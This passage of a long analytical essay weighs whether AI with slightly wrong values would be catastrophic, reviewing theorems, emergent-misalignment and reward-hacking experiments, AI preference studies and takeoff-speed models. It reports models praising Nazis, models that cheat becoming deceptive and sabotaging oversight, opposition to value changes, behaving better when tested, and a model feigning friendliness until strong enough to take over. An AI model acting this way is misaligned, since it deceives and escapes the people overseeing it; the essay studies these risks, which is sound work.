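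Pushing a neglected good to its lowest possible level needn't be terrible, because that level might be tolerable. A further theorem gives the conditions under which people can end up arbitrarily badly off. At least one neglected good must be able to fall far enough, and moving the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second condition holds, for example, in many cases where extra amounts of each good matter less and less relative to the resources they require. A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer summarised the result roughly as saying that the robot can do arbitrarily badly if it can reach an arbitrarily bad region. The theorem therefore shows how a neglected good gets pushed down, but we still have to work out how far it can fall.

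The harm in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example is fairly mild. A company recommends content to its users and cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the software maximises only revenue plus engagement quality, which are easier to measure. Each rises to about 7.1 while diversity and well-being fall to zero, for a total of 14.1. If the company started with plenty of diversity and well-being, this is a loss, but it still has 71% of the best attainable value. For a catastrophe, the software would have to keep gaining by pushing a neglected good ever lower, as a factory might keep saving money by dumping more poison in a river.

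### When a small omission is ruinous

A simpler example shows what makes the difference. Suppose we have 100 units of resources to divide between two goods, *a* and *b*, and a machine counts only *a*. It spends everything on *a*. How much we lose depends on how the two goods combine:

| Units of *a* and *b* | Value if it is √*a* + √*b* | Value if it is √(*ab*) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 (the best split) | 14.1 (100%) | 50 (100%) |
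| 90 and 10 | 12.6 (89%) | 30 (60%) |
| 99 and 1 | 10.9 (77%) | 9.9 (20%) |
| 100 and 0 | 10 (71%) | 0 (0%) |

If value is the sum of the square roots, the extra *a* partly makes up for the missing *b*, and 71% of the best possible value remains. If value is the square root of the product, none remains, because *a* is worthless without *b*. The gap widens with more goods. If a machine divides 100 units evenly among nine of ten goods, the sum keeps 95% of its best value, while the product still falls to zero.

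Yudkowsky's examples work because value in them seems to be a product of several factors, so losing one factor can remove almost all of it. Endless pleasure without variety, or endless discovery with nobody conscious to enjoy it, seems worth little or nothing. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) also treats value as a product of factors when he argues that an ideal future is fragile. But many values don't seem to work this way. A world without music would be poorer, though most of us would still want to live in it. I suspect human value is a product in a few places and more like a sum in many others. If so, machines would have to get a few things right, but mistakes about the rest would be tolerable.

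The table also shows why it matters how hard the machine optimises. Going from 90 units of *a* to 100 raises the machine's objective by only 11%, but under the product it leaves us with nothing. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies the same effect in a much more general model. Marklund and his colleagues point out that an untrained robot would fall over, which is useless but harmless, so the danger comes from competence. They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law: even with very little information about what people want, there is some goal and some degree of restraint that leaves people better off than having no useful machine.

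So far the machine has ignored *b* completely. Suppose it now counts both goods, but adds them up and values a unit of *a* 1% more than a unit of *b*. It still spends all 100 units on *a*, because by its measure every unit does slightly more good there. We lose everything, because the true value is the product of the two goods and *b* gets nothing. If the machine instead multiplies the goods but gives *a* too much weight, maximising *a*^0.6 × *b*^0.4, it splits the resources 60 to 40 and we keep 98% of the value. So a small mistake about how goods combine can be much worse than a larger mistake about how much each one matters.

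*When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, by researchers at Dovetail Research, proves a general result that a machine whose goal includes every attribute people care about can still trade them off at the wrong rates and choose the worst of all the efficient outcomes. In one example, a restaurant's AI has a goal that includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but it serves as many meals as possible and gives up satisfaction entirely. In another proof, the machine's values match ours almost everywhere, except for a thin spike where it rates the worst possible state as the best.

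These proofs concern which goals a test could miss, not which goals training is likely to produce. The Dovetail researchers acknowledge this and say that an optimist could dismiss their constructions as unnatural. I think that objection is reasonable for the spike but less convincing for the restaurant, because people often make mistakes about trade-offs.

### Humans would fail the test too

Goertzel thinks human values are fairly robust because they have already changed so much. The economist Robin Hanson made a similar point in a conversation with Grace, which Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Hanson said that civilization has a long history of changing its values and that we should expect this to continue. If small differences in values were ruinous, a medieval monk should find our world worthless, and we should be terrified of neighbours whose values differ slightly from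 ours.

Carlsmith takes this much further. He can't find an airtight argument for fragility, but he reconstructs the closest thing to one, which people call extremal Goodhart (after Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it):

1. Two slightly different sets of values can agree about nearly all familiar situations.
2. A superintelligence searches a far larger range of possibilities for the very best one.
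3. Out there the agreement breaks down, so the best outcome by one set of values is no better than a random outcome by the other.
4. A random arrangement of matter is worth nothing to us.

This argument applies to people as well as machines. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with one perfect experience repeated forever, or with a blissful life in a simulation. By Yudkowsky's standard, a future shaped by their values would lack nearly everything worthwhile. Classical utilitarians, who want to maximise happiness minus suffering, agree on most everyday questions with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and their families. Carlsmith extends the argument to your own future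 self, whom you couldn't trust either, because reading a book might slightly change your values.

He doesn't accept this conclusion, and neither does Yudkowsky. A pessimist could try to avoid it by saying that human values would converge if people thought for long enough, because we share genes, brains and ways of growing up. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended. When Soares predicts that AIs will go astray, he describes them as piles of messy, conflicting drives whose final goals depend on how they resolve their conflicts, and Carlsmith points out that this description also fits people rather well.

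The pessimists' better answer is that nobody has ever had enough power to test whether slightly wrong values lead to disaster. Human history has mostly happened around 90 and 10 in the table, where even the product leaves a good deal of value. So the fact that our disagreements haven't ruined the world is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do.

But Carlsmith thinks that many humans, even with that much power, would create something far better than a universe of paperclips. If he is right, values can differ quite a lot without disaster, and an AI's values may only need to be about as close to ours as other people's are. Pessimists can accept this, but then they have to show that an AI's values would be much further from ours than a stranger's are. If they reject it, they have to accept that even a machine that perfectly obeyed its makers would be a catastrophe for everybody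 else.

### Learning values from examples

The complexity of human values may not be much of an obstacle, because machines can learn from examples, as children do. Parents don't write down all of morality before having a child. Similarly, nobody has to write a description of boredom if a machine can learn it from millions of pages written by people who have felt it.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives the standard answer that an AI, like the pi machine, may know exactly what we want and still not do it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks understanding is enough, but it is less effective against someone who proposes to train the machine's goals, as well as its beliefs, on examples.

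For that proposal, Carlsmith quotes a stronger argument from Yudkowsky. When you have a false belief, your predictions eventually fail, which gives you a reason to correct it. But a machine whose values match ours in every case its trainers checked, and differ elsewhere, can become extremely competent without ever having a reason to correct the difference. Experiments are needed to find out how closely trained models match our values in unfamiliar cases.

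Marklund and colleagues argue that learning can't avoid the problem, because people would have to supply far too much information. They prove that a fixed goal that judges only outcomes requires at least (1/*p*) × *D* bits. Here *D* grows as safe outcomes get rarer, and *p* is the highest chance, averaged over the ways the world might be, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. The factor 1/*p* is there because the safe outcome you describe may be impossible, so the goal must also rank many alternatives. For an AI that maintains an electricity grid's software, they suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that there might be millions or billions of outcomes to rank.

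These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. In the simplest version of their model, if one outcome in a thousand is safe, we want a 90% chance of a safe one, and *p* is one in a billion, then the minimum is about 8.5 billion bits. That is roughly a gigabyte, which is a manageable amount. Marklund and colleagues expect safe outcomes to be much rarer. But they also assume that information about one outcome is no help in judging any other. A machine that knew a blackout in Paris was bad could not infer that a blackout in London was bad too, although the purpose of learning from examples is to make such inferences.

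They do consider machines that can generalise within groups of similar outcomes, but argue that this hardly helps if all the outcomes in a group are possible or impossible together, because reaching the group is then as hard as reaching any single member. I don't find this very convincing. A capable agent could nearly always find some way to reach the group "the power stays on and nobody dies", so *p* would be close to 1 and the minimum would be small.

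### Many machines instead of one

People live together without sharing all their values partly because nobody is strong enough to ignore everyone else. Carlsmith therefore thinks the problem of AI is partly about the balance of power. Some people hope that many AIs with different values would keep one another in check.

Pessimists answer that a balance among AIs may not include humans. If one AI wants paperclips, another staples and another thumbtacks, they might agree to divide the universe among themselves. Yudkowsky expects humans to be too weak to bargain for a share. Carlsmith largely agrees that people shouldn't expect to do well if every powerful agent is indifferent to their welfare.

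One of Carlsmith's readers replied that a similar argument would make ordinary population growth a threat. Every new person has slightly different values and reduces your share of the world's power, yet the reader doubted that life would be better with 800 million people on Earth than with 8 billion. The comparison suits AIs that trade with us and join our culture. The reader conceded that things could go very badly if AIs formed a coalition against humans.

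In the split of 100 units, if people who care about *b* keep only a tenth of the resources and spend it all on *b*, 60% of the value survives even under the product. So people with human values don't need to control everything, but some of them must be able to keep that tenth.

### Machines that accept correction

If people can change a machine's goal after it has started work, the goal doesn't have to be right the first time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a version of this. In their interactive model, the human checks the world at regular intervals and gives the robot a new goal covering whichever attributes matter most at the time. If the robot doesn't waste resources, and changes the world slowly compared with how often the human checks, each step improves the outcome until the most important attributes all matter equally. If the robot can also leave every unmentioned attribute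 alone, the process can end at the best possible outcome, even though each individual goal is incomplete.

Yudkowsky accepts that a machine could be safe without having exactly our values. Carlsmith quotes him describing two approaches to alignment. One is to build a machine that wants exactly what we would want on reflection, and let it run the galaxies without further human input. The other is to build a correctable machine, which "doesn't want exactly what we want" but still doesn't kill us and take over. He doubts that anybody can build the correctable kind, because a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from changing it.

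Turner tried to make mistakes easier to correct by rewarding an AI for its task while penalising it for changing its ability to do various other tasks. In small simulated worlds, this made the AI more careful about side effects, even when he picked the other tasks at random. The result is encouraging because nobody had to describe human values to get it. But Turner didn't think he had found a reliable way to stop AIs from seeking power. In the same thesis, he estimated that unless the field changed course, there was about a 70% chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years.

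Carlsmith is more hopeful, and in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* he describes a path to safety that relies on controlling both what AIs want and what options they have. An AI with slightly wrong values and no good opportunity to seize power could still do useful work, but it is hard to keep the AI in that position as it gets more capable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof of steady improvement fails if the robot can change the world faster than people can react, and a fast intelligence explosion would create such a robot.

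## What experiments on trained models show about AI values

In his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, Goertzel wrote that language models already show that intelligence and values aren't orthogonal, at least "to a limited extent". He added that training can meaningfully influence these models' behaviour, which he took as a hint that machines can learn values.

Trainability is odd evidence for his claim. If a company can train a model to be kind, it can presumably train an equally clever model to be cruel, which is what the orthogonality thesis would lead us to expect. It is good news for builders with good intentions, but it doesn't show that intelligence itself pulls values in a good direction. Two other results would show this better:

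1. Models' values improve as the models become more capable, even if their developers don't try any harder to improve them.
2. Giving a model bad values makes it less capable.

If models can turn bad while staying as clever, or become much cleverer without becoming morally better, that would count against his view. He could still dismiss this evidence, because he doesn't think larger language models will become AGI and is building his own system on a different design. Yudkowsky and Soares can't dismiss evidence from language models as easily, since their forecast is about AI built with anything like current methods.

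### Emergent misalignment

The best-known experiment on this subject began as an accident. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI fine-tuned GPT-4o, the model behind most versions of ChatGPT at the time. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. They used 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that hackers could exploit. None of the examples labeled the code as insecure.

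The researchers then asked the model about other subjects. Some of its answers praised Nazis, gave users dangerous advice or said that AIs should rule over humans. It gave answers like these 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Betley and his colleagues called this emergent misalignment and found that fine-tuning on secure code didn't cause it.

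Researchers at OpenAI got the same effect from bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than cartoonishly wrong advice. They also looked inside the models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, the model misbehaved, and when they suppressed it in the misaligned models, they behaved better. Their explanation goes like this:

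1. While learning to predict ordinary text, a model learns to imitate many characters, including nasty ones.
2. A nasty character is more likely than a helpful one to give bad advice.
3. Fine-tuning on bad advice therefore strengthens the nasty character, because this makes the training answers more likely.
4. The character brings its other habits along.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origin of such features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

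This gives optimists some reassurance. Training that made these models bad in one respect also made them bad in many others, in ways familiar from novels. Yudkowsky's thought experiments about fragile values, by contrast, remove one value, such as boredom, and leave the rest alone. If bad traits come together, good ones may too, and builders wouldn't have to install every human value separately.

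Pessimists can point out that 6,000 examples, a tiny fraction of what GPT-4o had learned from, were enough to replace one set of values with another. The computer scientist Maarten Buyl told Quanta Magazine that the work supports a growing suspicion that all current alignment methods are "highly superficial".

### How easily a model flips, and back

Wang and colleagues also reversed almost all of the misalignment in GPT-4o by training it on about 120 examples of secure code. A similar amount of correct health advice worked nearly as well.

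In a later experiment, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026, *An Emergent Mirage*) trained a smaller model on risky financial advice and then on sound advice. Only 40 sound examples seemed to cure it, and it then resisted a second attempt to corrupt it. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid improvement disappeared, and they could corrupt the model again. The experiment used only one model, so it doesn't overturn the OpenAI result, but it shows that a difference as superficial as answer length can look like a change of values.

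The original effect is also less common than the early reports implied. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models, scoring over a million answers in all. Only two of the 12 became misaligned in both of their training runs. The models usually learned to write insecure code well before their other behaviour got worse, so stopping training early could have avoided 71% of the cases of misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill.

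The two models that reliably became misaligned were among the largest, with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Models that started out better aligned also lost more of their alignment. If intelligence protected good values, the largest models should be the hardest to corrupt. Goertzel could answer that larger models draw broader lessons from the same examples, which would help if the examples were good. That seems plausible, but it makes the outcome depend on the examples.

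Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that models switch to an evil character. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how closely a model's internal representation of each of 822 prompts resembled its representation of the harmful training examples. The closer a prompt was, the worse the model's answer to it after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and "evilness". Presenting the same harmful content as code instead of advice roughly halved the effect. They also took the internal direction associated with misalignment from a model trained on insecure code and suppressed it in a model trained on bad medical advice, which made the second model worse.

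If they are right, language models have no single switch between good and evil. A model's values would be less closely linked than optimists would like, but training on a bad example would also affect its other behavior less than pessimists fear, and developers could partly predict which behavior would change.

### Whether bad values cost intelligence

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark of eight open models, comes closest to testing whether bad values make a model less capable. Harmful fine-tuning reduced capability by more than five percentage points in two of the models, while the other six stayed within 1.7 points of their original level. Most of the models could therefore learn bad behavior with little change in capability, which counts against the simplest version of Goertzel's claim.

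He could reasonably reply that fine-tuning comes after a model has acquired most of its intelligence, while the more plausible version of his interdependency thesis is about how minds develop. A brilliant adult who falls in with criminals stays brilliant, but this doesn't show that a child raised without affection would grow up brilliant. A fairer test would be to train large models from the beginning on very different moral examples and compare their abilities.

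Models can also develop bad values without anyone choosing harmful training examples. A model rewarded for completing tasks may learn to cheat, which researchers call reward hacking, much like the game-playing systems that moved in circles for points. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that models that learned to cheat also became more misaligned in other tests, while those that never learned to cheat didn't. Training prompts that described cheating as acceptable prevented most of this wider misalignment, apparently because cheating with permission is less likely to generalise to other wrongdoing.

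The experiment also tested teaching the same lesson beforehand, using documents which said that cheating was compatible with being an aligned AI. The model came to state this belief and defended it in debates, but it still became misaligned when it learned to cheat.

### Whether stronger models have more coherent preferences

A machine with a jumble of passing preferences would be much less like the pi machine than one that pursued the same goals everywhere. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested how consistent models' preferences are by asking 23 of them to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then gave each outcome *x* a utility with an average μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*). The chance that a model prefers *x* to *y* is

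P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)))

where Φ turns the gap into a probability, using the normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. When one set of such numbers correctly predicts choices that the researchers left out of the calculation, the model's preferences are fairly coherent.

The numbers predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models'. The largest models had circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, less than 1% of the time. More capable models also had preferences more similar to each other's, probably because they had learned from much the same text.

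Some of those preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. More capable models were also more opposed to having their values changed, as instrumental convergence predicts. Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that today's models resist such changes, however. More capable models were also more averse to gaining power by force, which a pessimist might not have expected.

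Three experiments from 2026 make these preferences look less like goals. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, made better and worse versions of 100 of the outcomes, with seven steps from worst to best. If you would rather have a cure for a mild disease than a new museum, you should also prefer a cure for a deadly one to the museum. So as an outcome improves, a coherent model should never choose it less often. The table shows how often three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed this test across all seven steps:

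| Model | Without reasoning first | With reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but the largest model did worse than the mid-sized one. The test is strict because one small dip counts as failure, so the models may be more consistent than their scores indicate. The result still undermines the idea that coherence simply grows with size.

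Preferences also depend on what a model is doing. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) collected over 1.2 million choices from five models while the models did tasks such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The broad order of their preferences stayed the same, but the rates at which they would trade one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of about 2.5. This makes it hard to give a single figure for how many American lives a model would trade for one Japanese life.

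Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they said they preferred. They entered seven models in imaginary competitions to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if they won. Judges who didn't know about the prizes chose the work done for an outcome the model preferred 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. When the prompt simply urged the model to do well, its work won 76.8% of the time.

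A person who cared about saving lives would presumably try harder when lives were at stake, and a superintelligence would presumably try harder to achieve its goal. These models had consistent preferences but apparently didn't act on them. They did produce worse work when a win would fund something plainly harmful, which suggests that they took the sponsor seriously. Pessimists therefore can't treat GPT-4o's strange exchange rates as proof of dangerous goals, or optimists a model's kind answers as proof of good ones.

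### Whether stronger models have better values

Coherent values can be terrible, so Goertzel also needs evidence that values get better. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) provides some. Takemoto gave 75 versions of language models thousands of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, and compared their choices with those of people around the world. A model ten times as large was about 21% closer to the human average, so a model a thousand times as large would be about half as far from it.

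This is a real trend in Goertzel's favour, though a slow one. But the dilemmas measure agreement with people, and people aren't always right, especially in choices such as whether to spare someone of higher social status. Larger models also know more about what people think, so they would probably answer more like people whether or not they cared about anybody.

*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) makes this worry more concrete. Ten leading models made almost identical choices in 3,000 everyday dilemmas, and their average choices matched those of 47 human participants almost perfectly. Yet the values that models claimed in a questionnaire matched the values in their choices only weakly, with a correlation of 0.32. (People did only a little better, at 0.41, so it would be unfair to call this a peculiarly machine-like failing.)

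Evidence from a long task is less encouraging. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), twelve models ran competing businesses and exchanged emails. The models that were better at making money were about as likely as the others to send misaligned messages (correlation −0.07). Twelve models are too few to rule out a moderate link in either direction, but if intelligence strongly improved conduct, we would expect some sign of it.

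### How far good test results can be trusted

A model can pass one test of its values and fail another. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks. It scored zero for misaligned behaviour on their main test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage attempts to oversee it.

Schreiber and Goldstein also tested whether stopping training early had kept their models safe. They took the early-stopped versions of the two models that had reliably developed bad behaviour and gave them adversarial prompts, which are written to provoke such behaviour. DeepSeek-V3.1 resisted these prompts about as well as a version trained on secure code. Qwen3-235B had looked safe in the ordinary test, but under adversarial prompts it behaved much like the version that had finished its harmful training.

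In both cases researchers found the problem by testing more widely, which optimists can count as a success. But wider testing only finds a problem if somebody thinks of the right test.

### Whether the pessimists' case can be tested

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, think pessimists have protected their view from any evidence. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they point out that millions of people use AI every day, often in situations unlike anything in its training, and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss this as weak evidence because developers repeatedly trained the models until they sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that we could dismiss anyone's good behaviour this way. They argue that if a colleague brings cookies to the office, we should assume the colleague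 is being generous unless we have specific evidence of a plan to poison everybody.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases of models blackmailing people in tests, cheating at programming, flattering users and praising Hitler, and say that these fit their theory that AIs have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is distinctly human. The studies of emergent misalignment mostly support that reply, since the nasty characters that models adopt seem to come from human stories.

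S.K., a user of the forum LessWrong, replied to the essay point by point. S.K. gave examples of stranger behaviour, such as GPT-4o's obsession with spirals, but also argued that AI with human drives would be little comfort, because making it safe might be as hard as preventing a nation from embracing Nazism. S.K.'s reply to the argument from everyday use is more important. No current model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model that wanted to take over would have no reason to try yet. Optimists and pessimists both expect this weakness to be temporary, so any safety that depends on it won't last. Leading models probably also recognise when people are testing them, and may behave better during tests.

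Pessimists count bad behaviour as evidence and ignore good behaviour, which can be reasonable. Suppose a kind model gives friendly answers 99% of the time, and a model that is only playing a friendly role gives them 98% of the time. One unfriendly answer doubles the odds that the model is only playing a role, while one friendly answer hardly changes them. But friendly answers add up, and if they are independent, a hundred in a row nearly triple the odds that the model is kind.

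This only works if the role-player slips more often than the kind model. If it never slips until it is strong enough to win, we can't tell them apart through friendly conversation. So Barnett and colleagues are right that this version of the pessimists' theory can't be tested by watching how today's models behave, but it doesn't follow that the theory is false. The cookie example works because we know from experience that very few colleagues are poisoners, and we have no such record for superintelligences.

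Researchers may be able to learn more by looking inside the models. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad advice or code into the training data, the toxic persona feature became more active once 5% of the data was bad, although the model still scored zero on their test of misaligned behaviour. If such methods became reliable, pessimists could say in advance what hidden signs of bad goals they expect to find as models get stronger, and would have to take it seriously if nobody found them. But Li and colleagues found that internal directions don't always carry over from one kind of training to another, which suggests that the methods aren't reliable yet.

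Barnett and colleagues argue more boldly that people get what they train for. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected humans for having children but produced people who also want other things, such as ice cream. Barnett and colleagues think this comparison is wrong because evolution could only adjust our genes, whereas training adjusts every connection in an artificial network. They compare training to upbringing instead, since a child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very likely condemn it too.

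The upbringing comparison seems closer to how language models learn, but emergent misalignment doesn't fit it easily. Betley's team trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the resulting model sometimes praised Nazis, which nobody had trained it to do. Li's team could partly predict where such behaviour would appear, but only after other researchers had found it by accident. Developers get roughly what they train for in the situations they check, and sometimes get unexpected behaviour elsewhere. So far they have been able to study that behaviour and train another model.

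## Whether progress will be gradual enough to correct mistakes

Developers can go on studying bad behaviour and training another model only if each mistake leaves them able to try again. Optimists tend to think it will, because they expect AI to improve gradually. Kurzweil draws smooth exponentials, and Goertzel's plan to learn from toddler-like AGIs needs the toddlers to grow up slowly. But "gradual" can mean three things:

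- *Smoothness*: AI abilities grow without sudden jumps.
- *Speed*: they grow slowly enough for people to notice a problem and fix it before a much stronger system arrives.
- *Resemblance*: weak systems fail in much the same ways as strong ones, so a fix that works on weak systems will also work on strong ones.

A tiger cub raised at home grows gradually, gaining a little weight every day, and takes a few years to reach adulthood. Its owner can spend all that time teaching it not to bite. But the adult tiger may not behave like the cub did. Even if it played nicely with its owner when it was small enough to be lifted by the scruff, it may not do so once it is strong enough to kill and eat a person.

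### The debate of 2008

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued in blog posts about whether one AI project could improve itself so fast that it took over the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is their word for very rapid self-improvement.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools that are good for improving one another and keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The nearest real case he knew of was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build tools for building better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few people have had such a head start, yet Engelbart lost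 most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds should do better than UberTool.

Yudkowsky thought "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. The other part of his explanation was the advantage that earlier wins give in later rounds.

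Hanson listed conditions that affect how far a winner pulls ahead of its rivals. The gap grows if success depends on a few crucial choices, and it shrinks if rivals share standards, buy from each other or learn each other's secrets. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added to it, but he and Hanson disagreed about which conditions would apply to AI. They therefore disagreed about whether the takeoff would be local, with one project leaving everyone else behind, or widespread, with the whole economy speeding up together.

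Mistakes are easier to correct in a widespread takeoff, where many projects advance together, because the others can learn from one project's failure and may be strong enough to contain it. In a local takeoff, where one project pulls far ahead, nobody else is strong enough to contain its failure. But a widespread takeoff could still be very fast.

In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff by speed alone, as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The world economy now takes more than twenty years to double, so even this "slow" takeoff would be the fastest growth in history. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought somebody would probably build an AI that was mediocre at improving itself before anyone built one that was great at it, and the mediocre one would already be changing the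 world.

### Smooth curves that leave no time

A simple model separates smoothness from speed. Let *A* be an AI's ability, starting at 1, and suppose the rate of improvement depends on how able the AI already is:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^*r*

The exponent *r* measures how strongly ability feeds back into progress. Kurzweil's equations, in which knowledge about computing grows in proportion to itself, are the case where *r* is 1. Then *A* = *e*^*t*. For any other *r*, the solution is *A* = (1 + (1 − *r*)*t*)^(1/(1 − *r*)). Here are three cases, with time in years:

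| Time since the start | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 1 year | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 18 months | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 23 months | 3.8 | 6.8 | 576 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

All three curves are smooth, though the one on the right only up to the two-year mark. On that curve, the first hundredfold increase takes almost 22 months, the second about two months, the third less than a week, and the fourth about 16 hours. Nothing real can become infinite, as this curve does at two years, so something would have to break the pattern. But that might not happen before the machines were far more capable than we are.

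The curves are also hard to tell apart early on. After six months they are within about 14% of each other, so anyone whose measurements were off by that much couldn't tell which curve they were on.

Even Christiano's slow takeoff may leave little time to correct mistakes. If world output followed the curve with *r* = 1.5, each doubling would take about 71% as long as the one before. After a doubling that took four years, the next would take 2.8 years, then 2, then 1.4, then 1. This is a slow takeoff by his definition, yet output would become infinite less than ten years after the four-year doubling ended.

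### Research returns and the three feedback loops

The value of *r* depends on how fast research gets harder. Forethought asks how many times AI software's efficiency doubles when the research put into it doubles. If this number, *m*, is above 1, progress accelerates once AI does all the research, and if it is below 1, progress slows.

If ability is proportional to all the research done so far, raised to the power *m*, and AI does new research at a rate proportional to its ability, then *r* = 2 − 1/*m*. Forethought uses an estimate for *m* of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which makes *r* about 1.17, with a range of −0.5 to 1.72. On the scale of the table, the central estimate gives an ability of about 11 after two years and infinity after six. The best available estimate is therefore consistent with nearly any outcome, since the low end gives an ability of only 2.5 after two years and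 the high end reaches infinity in under 17 months.

Forethought's other two loops are AI that designs better chips and AI that, with robots, builds more of them. They differ in how long each round takes and how far they could go:

| Loop | Main delay | Room for growth in effective computing power | Chance that progress accelerates, including any loops above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 10¹³ times | About 50% |
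| Chip technology | Many months to make enough of the new chips | A further 10⁶ times | About 75% |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | A further 10⁵ times, and more with solar power from space | About 90% |

The probabilities don't account for human obstacles such as regulation or war. If recent trends hold, the software loop alone has room for about four jumps as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

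The delays support the optimists' case, because an AI can't go through a hundredfold improvement in 16 hours if training its successor takes three months, though developers can fine-tune a finished model much faster. Forethought expects a software explosion to concentrate power among the owners of the chips and algorithms, as Yudkowsky feared in the 2008 debate. An explosion that needed new factories would spread power across many firms and countries, which is closer to what Hanson expected.

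### How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizons, explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, are the best-known measurements of AI progress. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success on a task to how long the task takes people. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this chance is 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, and the model usually finishes them much faster than people do.

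Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours.

Progress so far looks fairly smooth. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, noted that progress had sped up that year without any very large jumps, even though several companies had finished training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. Growth in the time horizon also looks somewhat faster than exponential. If the horizon were the *A* of the growth model and *r* were 1.5, a rise from one hour to 27 would have cut the doubling time from seven months to about six weeks.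 The doubling time actually fell to 3.6 months, and growing budgets and staff contributed to that fall along with AI.

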